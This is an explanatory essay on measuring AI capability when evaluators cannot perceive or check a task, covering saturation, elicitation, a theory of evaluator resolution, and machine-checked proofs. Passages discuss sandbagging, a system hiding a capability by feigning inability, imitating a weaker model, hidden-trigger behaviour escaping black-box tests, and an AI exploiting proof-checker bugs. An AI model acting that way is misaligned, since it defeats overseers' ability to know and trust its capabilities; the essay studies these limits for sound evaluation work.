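# Finding the limits of an AI system's competence on tasks its evaluator cannot perceive or understand

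## What is a capability ceiling, and what does it mean for an evaluator not to perceive a task?

A capability ceiling is the difficulty beyond which an AI system no longer succeeds reliably at a kind of task, even with help to perform at its best. Researchers call this help elicitation, and it can include careful prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. Each kind of task has its own ceiling, so a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) may have a high ceiling in algebra and a low one in planning a journey. The evaluator is the person, group or AI system that sets a test, marks it, or does both, and the examinee is the system being tested.

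Evaluators usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an answer key or another agreed way of marking. The scores matter mainly for what they imply about later use. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is predicting how it will do on tasks it has not yet met. A hospital that wants an AI system to read scans, or a government worried that a model could break into a power station's network, needs to know how far the system's competence reaches. Evaluators normally find out by setting harder and harder tasks until the answers go wrong, which works as long as they can recognise a wrong answer.

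### Reading a ceiling off a response curve

A response curve plots the probability that a system succeeds against the difficulty of the task. It typically looks like a stretched S lying on its side, close to 1 for easy tasks, close to 0 for very hard ones, and steep in between. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point to evidence that people and AI systems tend to err on the same items, given a good measure of difficulty, and that success at simple tasks such as addition and anagrams follows this shape. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

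P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability of success is one half.

The formula gives an examinee with an ability of 4 an 88 per cent chance of success on tasks of difficulty 2, 73 per cent at difficulty 3, 50 at difficulty 4, 27 at difficulty 5 and 12 at difficulty 6. An evaluator who knew only those five success rates would put the ceiling at 4, where the curve crosses one half. The choice of one half is a convention. Someone who needs the system to be right nine times in ten would have to stop at a difficulty of about 1.8, so a claim about a ceiling means little without the success rate. The choice of rate matters less when the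 curve falls more steeply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, but multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a slope that differs from benchmark to benchmark. With a slope of 3, the nine-in-ten point for the same examinee rises to about 3.3.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimate a ceiling from real data. From a collection of 16,108 questions, they kept the 3,785 that mainly demanded knowledge of natural science, grouped them by how much they required, and fitted a logistic curve to the answers of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The curve crosses one half at level 4.3, which is the model's ceiling. The model's average score on those questions was 62 per cent, but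 the average depends on the mix of questions. If the collection had contained its 699 hardest questions 500 times over, the average would have dropped below 40 per cent and the ceiling would have stayed at 4.3. Burden draws the same distinction between performance and capability using a program that solves mazes. The share of mazes it solves depends on which mazes someone chose, whereas the largest maze it can reliably solve is a property of the program.

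Some systems don't have such a regular curve. Burden asks how to interpret a chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur, and Zhou and colleagues note that language models can solve very hard college mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. No single number on the usual scale marks the ceiling of such a system. Either the scale measures what is hard for people rather than for the system, or the "kind of task" is really several kinds, each with its own ceiling.

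### Three limits that look alike

When scores stop rising, the examinee may have reached its ceiling. But the test may have run out, or the evaluator may have.

A test cannot distinguish between strong examinees when even its hardest questions are too easy for them. Suppose those questions have a difficulty of 3 and two examinees have abilities of 8 and 10. The formula gives them success rates of 99.3 and 99.9 per cent. On 200 such questions, the weaker examinee would miss one or two and the stronger probably none, so one or two misprints in the answer key could erase the difference. Researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, consider a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores have become statistically indistinguishable and are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. A test can also be too hard to distinguish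 between weak examinees. Ho and colleagues observe that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, although one is much more capable than the other.

The highest score a benchmark allows may be below 100 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues recount that OpenAI found a problem of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, where many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that reject working solutions. A model that wrote perfect code would lose marks on those tasks, and its scores would level off just as if it had reached the limit of its ability.

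The evaluator's own limit is harder to see from the scores, as an example from chess shows. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. The best program of the time, Mac Hack VI, plays decently but cannot compete with grandmasters, so the obvious method is to have grandmasters mark its moves. For decades, ranking programs by these marks would have matched their real strength. In the late 1990s the marks would have started to become less reliable, because the moves that grandmasters favour are not always the moves that win. About ten years later, every serious program was better than the best human player, and the marks would have been meaningless.

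If grandmasters had graded the programs' moves, scores would have risen until the programs played like grandmasters. They would then have levelled off or even dropped, since every good move that a grandmaster did not understand would count as a mistake. Manheim describes a medical version, in which a system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The system loses a mark for a false alarm, and the grading error is discovered only if the patient falls ill a year later and somebody goes back to check. So scores can level off or fall while a system is still improving, and the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the system or the evaluator has reached its limit. Chess escaped this problem because programs can play one another and the rules decide who won, but most work has no comparable way to settle the result.

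### Degrees of incapacity

An evaluator can fall short of a task in several ways, and they do different amounts of damage.

In the mildest case, the evaluator cannot solve the task but can check a solution. Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone who can multiply on paper can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633. The evaluator can still test the system almost as well as on tasks they can solve themselves.

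The problem is harder when the evaluator cannot check an answer either. Most readers cannot check a fifty-page proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and a doctor cannot check a treatment that contradicts everything they have learned. The evaluator still knows that there is a question and that the examinee has answered it, but has no direct way to grade the answer.

An evaluator may also be unable to tell how hard a task is. The horizontal axis of the response curve then has no scale, so "the difficulty at which success falls to one half" has no meaning. An evaluator who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge the task's difficulty. For example, a mathematician may know that specialists have failed for decades to solve a problem, and so have a fair idea of its difficulty, without being able to follow the proof that settles it.

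The most serious incapacity is failing to notice the difference that determines the answer. Suppose an examiner cannot tell red from green, and an examinee sorts forty cards into two piles. The cards are identical except that twenty are red and twenty are green. They all look the same to the examiner, who therefore cannot tell a perfect sorting from a careless one. More time would not help, and neither would harder cards in closer shades. The examiner would also have had little reason to set this test, because they see no difference to sort the cards by.

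An evaluator's resolution is the set of differences it can notice. It depends on more than eyesight. For example, a reader who knows no Japanese cannot tell a polite letter in Japanese from an insulting one. Evaluators can also lower their own resolution by the way they mark. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a worked example in which a judge who reads only final answers must treat a sound solution and a flawed one alike whenever both end in the same number. Instruments can raise resolution, as a colour meter would for the examiner with the cards, provided that the examiner knows there is something to measure and has grounds to trust the meter.

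This list overlaps with one that Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, drew up for what they call the post-comprehension regime, a situation in which present ways of benchmarking no longer measure any significant improvement in the strongest models. They name four conditions, at least one of which must hold:

- People can no longer reliably write questions at the frontier of what models can do.
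- No ground truth is available, because people cannot verify a reference answer even if a model proposes one. (Ground truth here means a correct answer that something other than the evaluator's opinion of the reply has fixed.)
- People cannot judge an answer as a whole.
- Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a real challenge from a question that is ambiguous or badly posed.

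The conditions about reference answers and whole answers both describe an inability to check, the first concerning the answer key and the second the examinee's reply. The condition about labels is an inability to judge difficulty, and Marro and colleagues explain well why it arises. A problem may seem hard because it needs a new idea, leaves something out, requires background the reader lacks, or has no solution, and the reader must solve it or come close to know which. The condition about writing questions is less closely tied to the inability to solve them. People can set questions they cannot solve (multiply two large primes and ask for the factors), but a setter who neither knows the answer nor understands the subject cannot guarantee that the question has an answer.

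The examiner with the cards does not fit clearly into any of the four conditions. Marro and colleagues work on mathematics, where everything relevant is written on the page. Their remedy depends on this, because a person who cannot judge a whole proof can often still judge one alleged mistake in it once somebody points to the line. Pointing to a card does not help an examiner who sees all the cards as the same colour.

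### Two meanings of "no ceiling"

Suppose a system answers every question correctly at difficulties 1 to 5. The evaluator may fairly report that no ceiling appeared within the range tested. The result gives a lower bound, which is a level the system has at least reached, but no upper bound, which is a level the evidence shows it does not exceed. The ceiling could be at 8 or at 80. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers but also keep to the speed limit. Their record therefore does not show whether they would remain safer than people at much higher speeds.

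"No ceiling" can also mean that the system would keep succeeding however hard the tasks became. This is a far stronger claim, though it can be proved for some tasks. Noughts and crosses, for example, has so few positions that one can check a program's play in every one. Theorem proving and drug design, by contrast, have no hardest task, so any finite test leaves harder ones untried. The two meanings are easiest to confuse on a saturated benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish real mastery of a task from a benchmark's loss of measuring power, but both produce nearly perfect scores.

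### How full the tests are in 2026

These problems already affect current systems. For each of 60 language benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected from a test of that size. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to settle the point.

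Having experts write the problems delays the point at which models can solve them, but recently not by much. According to Marro and colleagues, language models took roughly three years to pass 90 per cent on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic from 2021. FrontierMath reportedly took research mathematicians months to write and has a few hundred problems, some of which take an expert days to solve. It came out in November 2024, and by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 40.7 per cent on its first three tiers and 31.3 per cent on the fourth. Marro and colleagues also report that Grok-3 scored 93.3 per cent on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when they came out.

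Tests of dangerous abilities have also become saturated. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning in Stanford University's annual AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", and relays the account of David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has likewise described the skills that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests, but this takes experts' time. Romero and colleagues point out that human scores on the old test are also of little use for the new one, so each replacement loses the comparison with people.

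Researchers have proposed several ways to evaluate AI systems on tasks the evaluator does not fully understand. An evaluator can build a question backwards from its answer, so that the right answer is known in advance. In subjects with exact rules, a machine can check a solution step by step, as proof checkers do in mathematics. Some answers can be checked later, such as a forecast against the event or a diagnosis against the course of the illness. An evaluator can also ask the same question in several forms and look for contradictions between the answers. Difficulty scales estimate how hard a task is from its features or from how other systems performed on it. Models can compete directly, as chess programs do, if there is a rule for deciding the winner. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, who may be able to follow a dispute over a single step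 without understanding the whole. Finally, an evaluator can have another AI system judge the answers, but then needs a reason to trust its verdicts.

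## Why does a passed test show only a minimum?

When an AI system finds a security flaw in a program, the evaluator knows that the system can find at least that flaw. The evaluator learns much less from a miss, because the system might have found the flaw with better elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can therefore establish lower bounds on a system's abilities but not upper bounds. Mahran reaches a similar conclusion by studying the evaluator, which can only give marks for differences it notices. An examinee may therefore be better than its marks show, even if elicitation is perfect.

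### Nobody knows when elicitation is complete

Barnett and Thiergart write that there are "no principled methods" for telling whether evaluators have got the best performance out of a system. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows in a computer security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets a program write more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model itself had not changed, so the first score had greatly understated what it could do.

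Extra attempts can matter as much as better tools. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave small language models 100 tasks that involve operating a computer by typed commands. One, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded 42 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts it solved 85 per cent of the tasks at least once. When it had to choose which of its 32 attempts to submit, it solved 54 per cent. Which of these numbers describes its ability depends on how much help the evaluator allows. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, concludes that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a testing set-up unless it explains how they were elicited. The audit cites work by METR on tasks that take many steps, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

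Finding the best a system can do also requires a different kind of test from finding its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends using few tasks and letting people help. A person can step in when a server fails or a CAPTCHA blocks the system, since neither has anything to do with the ability being tested, but nobody could do this for hundreds of tasks.

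Fine-tuning, a powerful form of elicitation, trains the model further on examples of the task done well. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it fails for abilities beyond those of people, because nobody can write the examples. For instance, a system might be able to find a kind of security flaw that no human has thought of. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator worried about criminals using the system needs to elicit only the abilities that criminals could, but a system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

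This argument rests on experience. Elicitation has often brought out more ability than people expected, and no one can say when it will stop doing so, but that doesn't mean every system can do much more than it has shown. A perfect method of elicitation would remove the problem, but not the one Mahran describes.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

Twenty worked solutions to a problem can illustrate Mahran's argument. Each has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, and no two solutions match in both. A judge who reads only the final answers cannot distinguish the valid solution whose answer is 7 from the flawed one whose answer is 7, so for this judge the solutions fall into ten classes of two. Someone who reads only the reasoning has two classes of ten, and someone who reads both parts has twenty classes of one. Mahran calls such a sorting a partition. Every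 agent, meaning anything that receives inputs and replies to them, has a partition, so the idea applies to both evaluators and examinees.

The central assumption is that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. In symbols:

reply = E(P(s))

Here s is the input, P turns the input into a perception, and E turns the perception into a reply. If two inputs look the same to the agent, P gives the same result for both, so the agent gives both the same reply. This also holds for anything else the agent works out from its perception, including the marks it awards.

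A test consists of inputs and a marking rule that lists the acceptable replies to each. A test is gradable by an evaluator if the rule accepts the same replies for any two inputs the evaluator cannot tell apart. For example, the judge can grade answers to "Is the final answer even?" but not to "Is the reasoning valid?", because the right reply to the second question is "yes" for one of the solutions ending in 7 and "no" for the other. A judge who grades the second question anyway will mark "yes" the same way both times and must be wrong once. Longer marking instructions would not help if they still covered only the final answer.

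One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. Often neither agent is at least as sharp as the other. For example, the judge can tell a solution ending in 3 from one ending in 8, while a reader of the reasoning can't if both solutions are valid. But the reader can tell apart the two solutions that end in 7, which the judge can't. Mahran expects most pairs of differently built agents to differ in this way.

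### The echo test

The idea behind Mahran's test comes from *Perception Lie Paradox* (2012), in which Mahran imagined two agents, one of which says "Hello" while the other repeats the sound. The first concludes that the other has understood the word, even if it means something quite different to the other. Mahran then added a judge who can look directly at what the two agents perceive. The judge can establish that the perceptions differ if they look different, but can never establish that they are the same, because the judge's own perception may be too coarse to show a difference.

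The echo test turns this conversation into an examination. The evaluator sends an input, and the examinee passes if the evaluator cannot tell the reply from the input, so the reply doesn't have to be an exact copy. If the judge who reads only final answers sends the flawed solution ending in 7, either of the two solutions ending in 7 passes. The test requires inputs and replies to be the same kind of thing, as they are for a language model that receives and returns text.

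### Why extra sharpness leaves no trace

Suppose the examinee can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. Each of the examinee's classes then lies inside one of the evaluator's, because a class that overlapped two of the evaluator's would contain a pair that only the evaluator could tell apart. The examinee can therefore work out what the evaluator sees from its own perception. If a test is gradable, a reply that is acceptable for one input is acceptable for every input in the same evaluator class, so the examinee needs only one acceptable reply per class. It can therefore pass the echo test and any other gradable test in which every input has an acceptable reply.

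These replies don't depend on the examinee's finer distinctions. An examinee only as sharp as the evaluator could have given the same replies, so the evaluator cannot tell which of the two it is testing. More questions don't help as long as the examinee keeps replying this way. This can happen even if the examinee isn't hiding anything. Our judge gives the same mark to a system that checks every line of the reasoning and a system that skips the reasoning, because the judge never notices the extra work.

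If two inputs look the same to the examinee but different to the evaluator, the examinee gives both the same reply. In the echo test, that reply cannot look like both inputs to the evaluator, so an evaluator who tries both will see the examinee fail at least once. The same happens in any test where two inputs look alike to the examinee and have no acceptable reply in common.

An examinee that replies at random might pass by luck. If its reply suits one of the two inputs with probability p, it suits the other with probability at most 1 − p, so the chance of passing on both is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds a quarter. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing every time is less than one in a thousand.

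The results point in opposite directions because an agent can ignore a difference it sees but cannot respond to one it doesn't see. They also imply that no gradable test reveals more than the echo test about what an examinee can tell apart. An examinee can pass the echo test on every input only if it can tell apart everything the evaluator can, and any such examinee can also pass all the evaluator's other gradable tests.

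A pass on every input shows that the examinee is at least as sharp as the evaluator, but not how much sharper. Harder questions and better tools for the examinee do not change this, because the evaluator still notices only the same differences. Unless the examinee was trying to pass and knew what the evaluator would accept, a failure does not show that it misses a distinction. It may have misjudged the evaluator or underperformed on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging and have trained models to do it.

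### Four examinees and a second observer

Mahran compares four examinees on the twenty solutions. The full reader sees the reasoning and the final answer, while the answer reader sees only the final answer. The misreader also sees only the final answer, and reads every 8 as a 3. The careful misreader makes the same mistake but also sees the reasoning. Mahran then adds a second observer who reads only the reasoning. Together, the two observers accept a reply only if it matches the input in both its final answer and the validity of its reasoning. Counting the solutions gives each examinee's best possible score in the echo test.

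| Examinee | Best score with the judge alone | Best score with both observers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | 20 | 20 |
| Answer reader | 20 | 10 |
| Misreader | 18 | 9 |
| Careful misreader | 18 | 18 |

With the judge alone, the marks do not show which examinees read the reasoning. The full reader and the answer reader can both get full marks, for instance by always returning the valid solution with the right final answer, and their replies are then identical. The misreader gives the same reply to all four solutions that end in 3 or 8. This reply cannot end in both digits, so it is wrong for at least two of the four. The careful misreader also loses at least two marks, one on the valid solutions and one on the flawed ones.

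Adding the second observer changes the ranking. The answer reader must give the same reply to a valid and a flawed solution that share a final answer, so it can be right about only one in each pair. The careful misreader, which did worse than the answer reader when the judge was alone, now does much better. A coarse evaluator can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order for a purpose that depends on something the evaluator misses.

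A full reader that tries to pass now proves that it reads the reasoning, which it could not prove to the judge alone. But a full reader that keeps returning only valid solutions scores 10, the same as the answer reader and on the same inputs. The two observers have raised the minimum that a pass establishes, yet they cannot tell from these replies whether the examinee cannot read the reasoning or does not use it.

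### When another observer helps

A group of observers can tell two inputs apart if at least one member can, so a new member adds something exactly when it separates a pair that no existing member can. The second observer in the example would be a poor replacement for the judge, because it sorts the solutions into only two classes and the judge sorts them into ten. It is still a good addition, because it splits each of the judge's classes. An observer who reads only whether the final answer is odd or even would add nothing, since the judge can already see that.

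A second copy of the judge would not help either, except that averaging several verdicts from the same judge can reduce random errors. Likewise, a panel of AI judges gains little if its members all miss the same things. But a varied group can be more discerning than any of its members, which matters when no single evaluator is discerning enough for the task. The members have to pool what they notice, because if they only vote on whether a reply is acceptable, the majority can outvote the one member who saw the difference.

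An examiner can also discover that a difference exists without knowing what it is. The examiner who cannot tell red cards from green ones could number the backs of the cards, shuffle them and have a friend sort them several times. If the friend makes the same two piles each time, the friend must see some difference, but the examiner still cannot tell whether it is colour or a scratch on the surface, or which pile is red. Mahran makes the general point that an agent can discover that a supervisor sees differences the agent cannot, if the supervisor chooses to show this, but the agent cannot confirm that the supervisor's answers about those differences are right.

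This leads to a regress. Showing that an evaluator is sharp enough for a task would require a sharper evaluator, and the same question would arise about that one. An inadequate evaluator also can't be detected from the scores, because a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator is sharp enough.

### Why a system cannot report its own blind spots

Mahran concludes that a system asked where its abilities end can report what it has failed at but not what it has been missing. Its report, like any other reply, depends on the input only through what the system perceives. If two inputs look the same to the system when it meets them separately, it will report the same thing about both, and the report cannot reveal that they differ. Two inputs shown side by side make up a new input, and the system might notice the difference then.

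The problem is worse if the system has a reason to mislead. If it falsely claims to see a difference between two inputs, the evaluator can easily refute the claim by testing it on both. But testing cannot refute a false claim that it sees no difference, because the system can keep behaving as if the claim were true.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested the related question of whether models can predict which tasks they will fail. They had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was too optimistic, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could do. In a second experiment, they gave models a series of jobs chosen so that the models would fail about half. Even after seeing some of their own failures, the models still predicted that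 they would succeed more than half the time.

Suvarna and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88 per cent chance of success on one task and then failed all 32 attempts. A larger model, GLM-5.2, made the same forecast and succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts. An evaluator who relied on the forecasts would have judged the two models equally capable of the task. Across the 100 tasks described earlier, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points on average, and GLM-5.2 by 13.

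Other models' results can predict a model's behaviour better than the model's own account does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how they would behave in nine kinds of test and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Predicting each model from the average behaviour of the others gave 0.53. In the test of ability across different subjects, the correlation was 0.06 for the models' own predictions and 0.83 for the average of the other models. The second figure is high partly because models find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation in that test was specific to the individual model. Comparison with other models would be little help in judging an ability that only one system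 has.

These experiments show that self-reports contain some information about a system's limits. None of them tests Mahran's result directly, since a model can fail a task even when it perceives every difference between the inputs. A system can have reason to doubt its answer when it recognises that a task is hard, but a difference it does not perceive gives it no reason for doubt.

### How far the argument applies to real systems

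The echo test measures what an examinee can tell apart, which is only part of what a task requires. Telling inputs apart is necessary, because if two scans look the same to a system and only one shows a tumour, the system will get one of them wrong. But it is not sufficient. A person can see that two chess positions differ without knowing what to play in either, and a tape recorder would pass a spoken echo test in Japanese without understanding a word.

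Mahran accepts this and notes that many language models can copy their input word for word, so they separate practically all inputs. Mahran concludes that their wrong answers are failures of competence, and that passing the echo test establishes only a minimum that hardly anyone doubted. For such systems, the useful part of the theory is its account of what a pass leaves open.

Mahran proves that a sharp enough examinee can pass, but "can" means only that some rule leads from what it perceives to acceptable replies. The proof does not show that the examinee is able to carry out the rule. For example, a system that can tell all pairs of hundred-digit numbers apart "can" give every product in this sense, even if it is hopeless at arithmetic. The same problem affects imitation. The full reader can easily pass for an answer reader by ignoring the reasoning. But to pass for a particular weaker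 model on thousands of physics questions, a system would have to know which mistakes that model makes and reproduce them, and the theorem does not show that any existing system could.

The conclusion about upper bounds does not depend on such a feat. A more capable examinee could have given the same replies, so the replies alone cannot prove that the examinee is no more capable than it appears. The theory does not establish how likely it is that a given examinee is more capable than its replies show. An evaluator may still reasonably infer a limit from a system's failures, given good reason, independent of the replies, to believe that the system is doing its best. Mahran applies this to developers who argue that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. If their only evidence is how the system behaved in tests, they are assuming that it cooperated.

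Mahran's theory makes two simplifications that affect the minimum itself. First, it assumes that an agent either sees a difference or doesn't. A radiologist who spots a certain kind of tumour seven times out of ten fits neither description, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such cases. Second, it assumes that the evaluator tries every input. In the example with twenty solutions, the misreader might return a 3 whenever it sees an 8 and so fail only on the two solutions ending in 8. An evaluator who tested ten of the twenty at random would miss both of those solutions 24 per cent of the time and give the misreader full marks. Nobody can try every text that a language model might receive, and Mahran does not calculate how many trials would be enough.

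*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats this last problem separately, for models that behave differently under a hidden condition that rarely occurs in testing. If the condition occurs once in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 random tests will miss it about nine times out of ten. When they do, even a perfect evaluator cannot detect the difference, because the model never shows it. The paper proves that when the condition is expected to occur only a few times or not at all during testing, observing behaviour cannot establish whether a model is safe, although examining its internal workings may.

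### Measuring ability above the evaluator's own

Evaluators can measure systems beyond their own level. The limit in Mahran's theory concerns the differences that an evaluator can notice, and people can often notice the result of a skill they don't have. A beginner at chess cannot tell a brilliant move from a blunder but can recognise checkmate. If a program beats one grandmaster after another, the beginner has good evidence that it plays at least at grandmaster level. Similarly, someone who cannot factorise a large number can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying. Such results still establish only a minimum, but that minimum can be far above what the evaluator can do.

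The evaluator can also mark a test using something other than its own perception. Suppose the person who wrote the twenty solutions planted the flaws deliberately, numbered the sheets and kept a list of the flawed ones. The judge could then ask an examinee whether the reasoning on each sheet is valid, without showing it the numbers, and compare the replies with the list. A full reader could score 20. The answer reader would score exactly 10, because it has to give the same verdict on both solutions with the same final answer. The judge would have measured the ability to notice flaws it never looked at itself. A machine that checks each step could replace the list, as could the event itself if the task were a forecast. In each case the judge gains an additional observer, and the result is only as reliable as that observer. The judge cannot check the list by looking at final answers, so it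 has to trust the person who planted the flaws.

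## How can right answers be told from wrong ones without understanding the task?

The surest way to grade answers that the evaluator cannot judge is to choose the right answer first and build the question from it, as with the planted flaws.

### Building the question from the answer

An evaluator can set a factoring problem by multiplying two primes, such as 101 and 113, and asking which two primes have the product 11,413. Setting the problem takes one multiplication, but an examinee who tries dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) needs 26 attempts to find the answer.

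The gap between the work of multiplying and the work of factoring grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two ten-digit primes by hand takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Someone factoring the product by trying primes in order must try more than 50 million before reaching the first with ten digits. Better ways of factoring exist, but the work they take still grows much faster than the work of multiplying.

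The evaluator can set a factoring problem easily by multiplying primes together. No comparably short method is known for recovering the primes from the product, so the examinee has to search for them. The evaluator can check the answer by multiplying the proposed factors, even without a record of the original primes. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the planted answer is the only correct one. Planted answers to other problems may not be unique. Someone who draws a maze around a chosen path, for example, may accidentally leave a shorter one, and an evaluator whose answer key lists only the chosen path would mark the better answer wrong.

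Planting also works for tasks that depend on perception. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) generated images of 20 to 40 scattered objects and asked which colour, or which shape, occurred most often. One image had 14 red objects, 15 blue and 11 yellow. Ten crowd workers looked at 100 images for each question. On average, they got the colour right 84 per cent of the time and the shape only 54 per cent. An evaluator who saw no better than these workers would have marked many answers wrongly, but the right answers were known because the program that drew the images had recorded how many objects of each kind it drew.

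Planting known answers works only where somebody can construct them. Nobody can plant a cure for a disease that has none, and a person who plants flaws in a proof will plant only the kinds they can think of. Planting can also leave traces. If someone adds artificial tumours to real scans, a system might learn to recognise the editing and score well without being able to find real tumours. A perfect score on planted tasks means little unless the evaluator knows how hard the tasks are, which requires a difficulty scale.

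### Having a machine check the steps

An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare against, but in mathematics a computer can check a proposed proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. This takes no insight, so a computer can check a proof far too long for anyone to read.

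The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Zeta is zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly one half. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

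The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools agreed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
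- Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers, had accepted the proof.

They used several checkers because a checker is a program and may have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, points out that Lean has already had one bug that undermined its guarantee, and that an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might exploit another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

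No checker can confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis was also nearly false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that this first version mistakenly did not exclude 1. If the assigned value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a counterexample, making the statement false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value happens to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm,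 but the statement now excludes 1 anyway.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a false statement is eventually noticed when nobody can prove it. For example, if someone had stated Fermat's theorem only for n = 3, a careless reader could take a valid proof of that case for a proof of the whole theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but anyone who saw only that the code passed could have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been verified.

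With a machine check, the evaluator therefore doesn't have to understand the proof, but somebody still has to read and understand the statement being proved. For the Riemann proof, the statement is about twenty lines long, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. In another recent case, the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

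The Riemann proof gives a lower bound on the ability of Alpöge and Claude working together. The certificate would be the same whichever of them had the ideas, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A failure to find a proof would be even weaker evidence of inability than most failures, since the statement might be false.

Programs allow a looser kind of machine check. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes how evaluators run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For example, a program for finding the greatest common divisor should return 5 when given 15 and 20, but a program that always returns 5 would also pass this test. Testing more inputs would expose that program, though a subtler error can go undetected if it affects only inputs that no one thought to try.

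### Looking the answer up, or waiting for it

Many tasks, like a game of chess, have a result that anyone can see once it exists. Sometimes someone has already recorded the result by other means.

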